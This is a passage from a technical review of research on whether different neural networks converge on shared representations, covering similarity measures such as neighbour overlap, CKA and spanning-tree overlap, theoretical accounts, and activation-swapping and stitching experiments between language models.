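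For the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, which is 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance isn't enough to show convergence. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

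With a million inputs and k = 10, better language models also no longer had a clearly higher overlap with DINOv2. The trend returned when k was 1% of the inputs, or 10,000 neighbours. The agreement that increases with capability is therefore about broad neighbourhoods, such as which images show vehicles.

Koepke and colleagues checked whether the trend continues in newer language models, using the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the overlap of stronger ones. For four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or by a common-sense test. They used only DINOv2 as the vision models, which may limit the overlap, and left scaling up both the language and vision models to future work.

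Low overlap could also mean that the captions omit what the vision model represents. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased the similarity, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, vision and language models were only 51–58% as similar to each other as vision models were when measured with RSA, compared with 83–92% with CKA. Most of the agreement lay in the largest principal directions, since RSA was 0.75 with only the top three and fell to 0.55 with all of them. This is good evidence that richer descriptions don't close the gap, although a single vector may also be a poor summary of a 500-word caption.

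Neighbour overlap can fall because one type of data is more densely sampled, even if the models haven't changed, which is a weakness of the measure. In another experiment, adding several generated images for each caption lowered the overlap, because an image's nearest neighbours were then often other images for the same caption, while the captions had no such near-copies.

Shi and colleagues reply that when the collection grows and k stays the same, agreement is tested at shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall. In their test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384. When k = 10 and k = 100 were the same fraction of the images, their results differed by at most 4%.

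However, this reply is not enough to defend the original claim. Repeated runs of one Pythia model kept nearly the same overlap in the same test, and pairs of vision models lost overlap more slowly than vision–language pairs did. Comparing shorter distances therefore reveals a real difference between vision and language models. Both groups accept that the agreement is stable at a coarse scale, which leaves the question of whether that counts as convergence. It does not meet the standard of the idealised argument, in which the learners agree on every distance.

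### Shared structure without shared distances

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It is global rather than local, and it depends on the size of distances. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by adding a global measure that ignores the size of distances, called spanning-tree overlap. Each model's minimum spanning tree links all n inputs through n − 1 connections, called edges, with the smallest possible total length. The overlap is the share of edges that two models' trees have in common.

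For the same 204 pairs of models, spanning-tree overlap was above chance every time and generally rose with model capability, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or edge a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|difference in log distance| / τ).

A smaller τ gives less weight to distances that differ. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of each average score remained.

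| τ | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable, since no weight can exceed 1. More importantly, the upward trend with capability flattened as τ became smaller. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

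A uniform 10% mismatch would produce roughly the scores seen at τ = 0.1. Distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little, so even 10% can be the difference between a near neighbour and a distant one. Applying the same weights to two training runs of one model would show how strict a test models can reasonably be expected to pass.

Shi and colleagues question how global the tree is. For six inputs at positions 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 100 to 101 and 101 to 103, and one long edge joins 3 to 100. Every edge except the long one connects an input to its nearest neighbour. This is typical, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour.

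In 136 pairs of vision and language models, edges joining a point to its nearest neighbour made up about 88% of the edges that the two spanning trees shared. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap at k = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their two measures. Any additional global information has to come from the remaining edges. Their overlap was above chance in at least 93% of pairs, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this additional shared structure grows with model size.

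They also tested whether the models' distances differ only in scale, for example because one model stretches long distances more than short ones. Fitting a curve that only had to preserve the order of the distances, instead of a straight line, typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. So the models also differ in which pairs of inputs are further apart.

### How the criteria are related

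Shi and colleagues arrange the competing criteria in a lattice, an ordering by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, the main levels are, from strongest to weakest:

1. All distances between inputs are equal.
2. All distances are equal up to one common factor, which is what a CKA of 1 means.
3. All distances have the same order, as in RSA with a rank correlation of 1.
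4. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours, or the two spanning trees are the same. Neither of these implies the other.

Huh and colleagues' idealised learners meet the strongest criterion, but the evidence from real models is about nearest neighbours. If the Platonic hypothesis holds exactly, so does the Aristotelian one, but the reverse isn't true.

This ordering doesn't carry over to imperfect scores. An earlier example had a CKA of 0.999 and a neighbour overlap of zero, so a rising CKA doesn't guarantee a rising overlap. The lattice also mainly classifies results and doesn't predict which criteria real models will meet. A claim of convergence should still state its criterion, the layers compared, and k as a fraction of the inputs, because each of these choices has changed the conclusion in at least one study.

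### What models would converge towards

A rising similarity score doesn't show what models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the Platonic endpoint is unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation. The idealised argument partly answers this objection by specifying a representation whose inner products equal PMI. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) instead starts from one hidden space that generates all observations. It notes that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning recovers such a space, so on this reading the common target is still an assumption.

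**Different training objectives.** The representation a model converges to can depend on its training objective, even in an idealised world. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives in a small artificial world where both have a known best solution. With enough data, the two objectives produce distances in the same order but of different sizes. If one gives a squared distance of D, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a parameter of the training objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so the second is no longer twice the first. Matching the order of distances exactly took about 17 billion examples for just eight inputs. In real image networks trained with the two objectives, even the nearest neighbours differed in all 64 pairs.

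**The JEPA theorem.** Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove convergence for joint-embedding predictive architectures. These models learn to give similar vectors to observations that belong together, called positive pairs, while another part of the objective stops all vectors from becoming the same. The theorem makes four assumptions:

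- The world has finitely many states, and each type of data shows every state differently.
- All types of data use the same positive pairs of states.
- Each model reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data.
- That solution is unique except for rotations.

Under these conditions, every model minimises the same function of the underlying states. They must therefore all learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if one has processed only images and another only text.

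The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the solution is unique. This assumption fails when each positive pair contains the same state twice, the case named in the title of *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), so the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a model assigns a number to each of four states, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the positive pairs link state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, the best solution is (1, 1, −1, −1) or the same numbers with their signs reversed. If each pair instead contains the same state twice, its two numbers always match, so (1, −1, 1, −1) is just as good and two models can learn different representations.

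It also offers little direct support for convergence between the vision and language models in the experiments. Those models were trained on different data with different objectives, so they had no common set of positive pairs.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy propose that models converge on which attributes each thing has. They assume that each thing has only a few attributes, and that its representation is approximately a weighted sum of those attributes' directions. The directions must be nearly at right angles, the weights must stay within a limited range, and the noise must be small.

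Suppose a model represents each animal as a vector of length 1, made up of four equally weighted attributes. If "dog" and "cat" share three attributes, their inner product is 3/4. If "dog" and "shark" share only one, it is 1/4. Another model could use entirely different directions and slightly different weights and still place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "shark". The two models would share neighbours but not exact distances, as in the Aristotelian hypothesis.

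This account may also explain the results of Koepke and colleagues. In a collection of millions of items, many share the same number of attributes with a dog, so which one is closest depends on weights and noise that differ between models.

Bangachev and colleagues support their account with two experiments. Features extracted by sparse autoencoders were typically more similar between models than the original representations. Frequent English words also had more similar representations between models than rare words did. They expected this because more training examples should reduce the noise. Tokenisation may contribute to the second result, because rare words are more likely to be split into several tokens.

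Another proposed explanation for the higher CKA of wider models is that a wider layer has room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another, so the models' representations could actually be more similar. This may be true, but the CKA scores still need calibration. Shuffling the inputs measures the chance level of the actual activations, whether or not they have this structure.

**Language as the target.** In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) claim that other types of models converge towards the structure of language. Their explanation assumes that learning compresses its input and that strong compression favours discrete, combinable parts like those of language. Their measure finds an input's nearest neighbours in one model, then finds those neighbours' own nearest neighbours in another model, and counts how often the original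 input is among the results. The score can change when the models are swapped, and they interpret this difference as a direction of convergence.

The score was 0.577 when the language model came first and 0.566 when the vision model did. The difference was positive in 530 of 638 pairs of models, but several findings count against the interpretation:

- Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on artificial data show that a difference in how tightly the points cluster can produce the same asymmetry by itself.
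- The difference didn't depend on model size, whereas movement towards language should become visible as models grow.
- Models of three-dimensional shapes had a larger asymmetry towards vision (0.046) than towards language (0.030).

The measurements do show a small, consistent difference in how the neighbourhoods are arranged, but they don't show movement in either direction.

Finding a common structure would not establish what it represents. Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how representations function in tasks.

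### Shared training data as another explanation

Models may also become alike because they learn from the same material. Koepke and colleagues find it unsurprising that models agree on broad categories, given that their internet data overlap. Language models from different developers train on many of the same web pages, and many vision models train on photographs from the web. Even unpaired images and texts can make models more alike, because people photograph and write about many of the same things, often in the same combinations.

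The idealised target depends on the training data, because PMI describes how often things occur together in those data, which can differ from how often they do in reality. Suppose dogs and balls occur together four times as often as chance on the web, but only twice as often in everyday life. Ideal learners trained on web data would converge on a PMI of ln 4, although the value in everyday life is ln 2.

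The original 1,024 captions come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so memorisation of these captions could also explain part of the trend. Testing the models on captions written after their training ended would address this.

Shared data can't easily explain the whole trend. Models of different sizes in one family often train on much the same data, yet their neighbour overlap with vision models usually rises with size. Huh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which image networks trained on two different datasets were similar enough to be joined into one working network. But capacity and shared data are compatible explanations, since greater capacity may make larger models converge while the data they share determine what they converge on.

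Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers' choices could also make models more alike, because researchers often aim for human-like behaviour and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

To test whether overlapping training data causes convergence, researchers could train pairs of small and large models on two text collections with no sources in common, and compare them with pairs trained on a single collection of the same size. If similarity increased equally with model size in both cases, overlapping documents would not be the main cause. The two collections could still reflect the same human writing habits, though. Testing whether models converge on a representation of the world, rather than of what people put on the web, would require data gathered in another way, such as continuous video from cameras that aren't aimed at subjects people find interesting.

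## Testing whether one model can use another's representations

A similarity score compares two models' vectors but not how later layers use them. Suppose two models have identical vectors at layer 20, with one coordinate for how positive a film review is and another for how long it is. If model 1's later layers use only the first coordinate and model 2's use only the second, every similarity score is perfect, yet the outputs are unrelated. Two models can also produce the same outputs from dissimilar vectors, as in the earlier example of two runs with identical predictions and a CKA of 0.47. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of representations and similarity of function can be completely independent.

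Similarity scores can also be well above zero on meaningless text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were most similar on natural sentences but still scored 0.31 on lists of invented words. To find out whether one model can use what another computed, researchers have to insert activations from the other model into it and see how its output changes.

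### Stitching and swapping

Stitching runs a text through the first layers of one model, the donor, converts the result with a fitted map, and feeds it to the later layers of another model, the recipient. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched image networks this way in 2015. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues later presented stitching as a complement to CKA because stitching tests whether layers are interchangeable.

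A swap is more selective because it replaces a single hidden state (one token's activation vector at one layer). The researcher runs the donor on one prompt, takes one of its hidden states, maps it, and substitutes it for one of the recipient's on a different prompt. Steering adds a mapped direction to the recipient's activations instead of replacing them.

### What a fitted map can smuggle in

The map is the weak point of all these tests, because it can do some of the work itself.

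A rotation can't separate inputs that the donor places together, but it can fit unrelated data. Suppose both models are 4,096 wide, and each represents 1,000 facts as vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Some rotation then maps every donor vector exactly onto a vector in the other model, even if the vectors are paired at random, but that rotation wouldn't help map a new fact.

An unrestricted linear map can fit almost any 1,000 vectors at this width, as noted earlier, and it can also amplify weak signals. If the donor encodes a country along a direction with a variance of 0.01 and the recipient uses one with a variance of 1, the map can multiply the donor's values along its direction by ten to match. A successful transfer shows that the donor encodes the information, but not that the information is similarly prominent in both models.

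A nonlinear map can compute the answer. If researchers train it to make the recipient name the right capital, it may simply learn a table of countries and capitals. Fitting the map to match the recipient's states, without using its answers, makes this less likely. Several controls help with all three kinds of map:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test on subjects that the map never saw, not just new sentences about the same ones | Memorised pairs |
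| Fit the map to randomly paired states | Success that needs no real correspondence |
| Insert the donor's state without a map, or with a random rotation | Effects of disturbing the recipient |
| Insert the recipient's own state from the other prompt | Blaming the map for failures of the swap itself |

The last control gives a ceiling for the mapped states' success rate. If inserting a recipient model's own state produces the expected output only half the time, inserting a mapped state can't be expected to work much more often.

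### Swapping facts between models

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a blog post from Stanford's Hazy Research group, uses all of these controls except the unmapped state. In its main example, the recipient's prompt is "The capital of Germany is". The researchers replace the recipient's state at "Germany" with a mapped donor state from "France" and check whether the recipient then generates "Paris".

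Their map is

mapped state = recipient's mean + s × R × (donor's state − donor's mean),

where R is the rotation that best aligns the two models' centred states and s is the ratio of their overall spreads. It is fixed by a formula, with no gradient training. They tested 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor–recipient pairs. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each test used only facts that both models could recall. No subject appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The validation facts determined which layers to swap.

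With the rotation, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps, compared with 55% for the recipient's own state and at most 2.2% for random or shuffled rotations. For each pair, the rotation recovered between 60% and 93% of the accuracy achieved with the recipient's own state, with a median of 73%. The average was about 42% for the nine pairs from the same family and 40% for the other eleven, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a shared design or training recipe.

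More flexible maps rarely did better. Ridge regression, a linear map with a penalty on large weights, beat the rotation in one pair and lost in 11. The same was true of a small neural network. But much of ridge regression's disadvantage seems to come from its output vectors being too short, because a map that minimises squared error predicts vectors close to the average. If the rotated donor states have an overall correlation of 0.6 with the recipient's, for example, the scale with the least error is 0.6 times the one that matches the spread. Using the least-error scale made the rotation worse in 13 pairs and better in none. With its output rescaled, ridge regression beat the rotation in four pairs, lost in three and showed no significant difference in the other 13.

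A rotation between only the first 256 principal components of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. That would be a transfer accuracy of roughly 30%, using about 6% of the directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Testing the recipient on its own states reduced to 256 components would show how much of the loss comes from discarding directions and how much from a poorer match between models. Chaining two rotations through an intermediate model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

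### What factual recall leaves untested

Cheng, Liu and colleagues interpret the inserted state as a key, which the recipient's later layers use to look up the answer in its own weights. But the donor's state at "France" might already contain "Paris". Both models can recall every fact in the main test, so the result doesn't show whether the recipient looked up the answer or the donor supplied it. The same doubt applies to their finding that rotated donor states recovered 18% of "dark memories", facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. It would help to test subjects whose answers only the donor could have learned, such as events after the recipient's training ended. If the recipient then gave the right answer, the donor must have supplied it.

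Recall is also an easy test of an inserted state, because the recipient's prompt still contains the relation ("the capital of") and the state only has to identify the subject. The recipient doesn't have to combine two facts, continue a calculation or write more than a short answer. The researchers also excluded facts that either model failed to recall, so the accuracy applies only to knowledge the models share.

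### Models that share no language

In most of these pairs, both models were probably trained on many of the same web pages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing small models, each trained on a single language. English made up at most 0.1% of the text in the non-English training sets. On translated sentences, the last layers of 36 pairs of these models had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

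They then fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 others:

| Map | Correct translation is the nearest vector | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Linear map with an offset | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The flexible maps had lower fitting error but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rotation did better because it preserves angles, which determine the nearest vector under cosine similarity. Low error is therefore not enough to choose between maps.

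The swap test used the same rotations on prompts about capital cities. The rotations had been fitted on whole sentences from news and other sources, so they could not have learned a table of capitals. This is a stronger safeguard than holding out some of the facts. Across five languages, the rotated English states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for each recipient's own states.

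These percentages aren't comparable with those of Cheng, Liu and colleagues, because a swap counted as a success if it made the donor's answer any more likely, which random states do about half the time. For English to German, the result was 85% with a ceiling of 98%, which is 73% of the way from chance (50%) to the ceiling. The researchers also replaced the state in every layer from a starting layer onwards, and picked that layer using the same results they reported, which could inflate those results slightly.

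A small French–English experiment suggests that the match depends on what the models have learned. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted a rotation between the token embeddings of a French model and GPT-2 on 194 word pairs. The rotation found the right translation for 69% of 48 other pairs, compared with 25% when the English model was one of matched architecture that had failed to learn English grammar. The difference is large even for so few words, but it comes from only one failed model.

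### Comparing the effects of directions

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how changes to a state affect the output, whereas swaps test whether a recipient can use a particular state. For every word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the word's score, averaged over many contexts. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation between two models' directions, then used the rotation to steer the recipient towards 300 other words.

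A good steering vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" less so. To score each rotated vector, Murphy and Brostow recorded how it changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated these changes with those produced by the recipient's own vector. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were 92% as high. Rotations fitted on shuffled words had correlations of zero or below.

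Reporting a rotation's effect as a percentage of the best linear map's effect can hide that both effects are weak. Rotating vectors between language models and image classifiers never trained on text achieved 84–85% of the linear map's effect but only 20–23% of the effect of the recipient's own vector.

Murphy and Brostow point to normalisation as a reason why a rotation might be enough, even though two models with identical outputs can differ by any invertible linear map at the final layer. Before each step, a transformer rescales the residual stream's vector to a standard length. If one coordinate were twice as large, this rescaling would shrink some inputs' vectors more than others, and the next weights couldn't undo that uneven shrinking. A rotation leaves every length unchanged, so the next weights can undo the rotation. Normalisation thus fixes the angles within one model but, as Murphy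 and Brostow acknowledge, it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles.

### Borrowing another model's output layer

Gorbett and Jana fitted a linear map with an offset from the donor's final hidden states to the recipient's, then used the recipient's output weights to choose each token. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which random guessing would get about 25% right.

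| Donor | Recipient's output weights | Donor alone | Recipient alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

The combined accuracy follows the donor's accuracy. Qwen still gets 68% with the output weights of Gemma, which does no better than guessing by itself. The donor has already computed the answer, and the recipient only converts it into tokens. This is evidence that the models' output spaces are compatible, but it tests very little of the recipient.

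Some pairs could also produce coherent text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenisers split text the same way. Human raters gave the better combined models an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good unmodified models.

When Gorbett and Jana mapped states from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the network, accuracy dropped to 0%. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But as they describe the test, the mapped states went straight to the recipient's output weights and skipped its remaining layers. The recipient's own middle-layer states might also fail if treated this way, and the experiment did not include that comparison. Swaps that let the later layers run succeed much earlier in the network, so the 0% is probably due to inserting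 the states at the output weights.

Gorbett and Jana also tested vectors from embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors for search and classification. A classifier trained on one model's vectors usually lost only a few points of accuracy on mapped vectors from another. However, a linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, and they had fitted the map on the same task. When they fitted it on unrelated text rather than the full task data, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 58–66% for sorting questions by type, and from 92–93% to 71–86% for sorting news by topic. They call the relationship largely independent of the task, but these losses suggest that part of the map's success was specific to the task.

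### Translating embeddings without pairs

All the maps so far were fitted using known pairs of matching vectors from the two models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates between embedding models without any such pairs. This can work because the shape of a set of points may determine how to match it with another set. If one model places three texts at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 10, 11 and 13, only one matching preserves all the distances. If the three points were equally far from one another in both models, all six possible matchings would be equally good, so the shape would not determine which was correct.

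Their method, vec2vec, trains an adapter for each embedding model and a shared network that together convert all the vectors to a common space. They tested translations into the vectors of an embedding model called GTR, searching for each text among 8,192 candidates:

| Method | Average cosine with the true vector | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
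| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points as a whole by minimizing their total mismatch, had a cosine similarity almost as high as vec2vec's but didn't identify the texts. A shared average can inflate cosine similarities, so the ranks are better evidence.

Without pairs, the map couldn't memorise which vectors correspond, so this result is stronger evidence than a good fit to paired data. However, it depends on similar texts, since the training and test texts came from the same collection of search questions. It also concerns finished embeddings, so it doesn't show that a language model could continue its computation from another model's translated state. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem using linear transformations.

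### Similar representations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding*, the comparison of 16 language models mentioned earlier, reaches a more sceptical conclusion, claiming that models share the way they process inputs but not the way they reason. It tests the models on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. None of its experiments inserts one model's activations into another. Its evidence consists of similarity scores, probes and deletions, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

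The paper divides each model at the first layer where a probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. The CKA scores given earlier are 0.875 for the layers before this point and 0.274 for the layers after it. The paper uses uncalibrated CKA, but an inflated chance level is unlikely to explain the gap. By the rough formula given earlier, raising a true score of 0.274 to 0.875 with 800 problems would require a participation ratio of about 660.

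Outlier coordinates are a more plausible cause, since they are common in last layers and can dominate CKA. The last layers also convert the answer into each model's own vocabulary, so models could reason similarly and still have different representations there. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers but doesn't explain how this is consistent with the CKA of 0.274 after the decision.

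Models' representations were more similar on problems that most models got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The two groups contained 201 and 224 problems, so their chance levels should be close. But they may contain different mixtures of the four subjects, and CKA is high whenever two models both separate the subjects clearly. Within subjects, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for truthfulness, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics, where models were more similar on the easier problems. These gaps average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together.

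Randomly initialised networks had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained networks did (0.612). Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Chance overlap is about 0.006 whatever the dimension, so a difference in dimension can't explain the result.

An untrained transformer roughly averages random vectors for the words in a prompt, so prompts with many words in common get similar vectors in every such model. The paper infers from the lower score that training drives models apart, but training could also lower the score by replacing this shared sensitivity to wording with a shared arrangement of meanings. Removing the effects of word overlap, prompt length and subject from both sets of scores would test this.

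Whether trained or random networks score higher also depends on what researchers compare. For the directions that affect the output, Murphy and Brostow found a debiased CKA of 0.78 in trained models and 0.57 after they randomised the layers. The randomised models kept their trained output weights, so they were partly trained. The high score for random networks is still a good reason not to treat a raw CKA of 0.6 or 0.8 as evidence of learned convergence.

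**Shared signs of a correct answer.** Researchers trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time on those models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. A transferred probe would need a map between the models' coordinates, and the paper doesn't describe one.

Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers to the five problems that all 14 models in the main group solved. That is about one answer in 70, if each model contributed five. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7%. At least ten models had solved each of these problems, so the answers may be especially hard to disrupt. The paper does not report removing random directions for comparison, or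 retraining the probe to check that the information was gone.

Even a perfect deletion would be weak evidence for or against shared reasoning. A probe can predict whether an answer is correct from the problem's length or the difficulty of its subject. A model doesn't need that information to solve the problem, so removing it should leave most answers unchanged. Several models could still share the facts and intermediate results that they do use.

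The scores show that CKA is a poor guide to whether models give the same answers. Pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906), although the sets of problems varied in size, which affects the CKA expected by chance. Supporting the stronger claim about reasoning would require replacing one model's state with another's partway through a reasoning problem, and using the recipient's performance with its own state as the upper limit.

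Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, came close to testing whether one model can use another's representations. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and used it to transfer intermediate states on multi-step problems. The mapped states had a normalised cosine of about 0.97 with the recipient's, but they report that the transfer did not pass on useful reasoning. Both models are very small, so the donor may have had little useful reasoning to pass on. Repeating the experiment with models that reliably solve such problems would show whether the map or the models limited the transfer.
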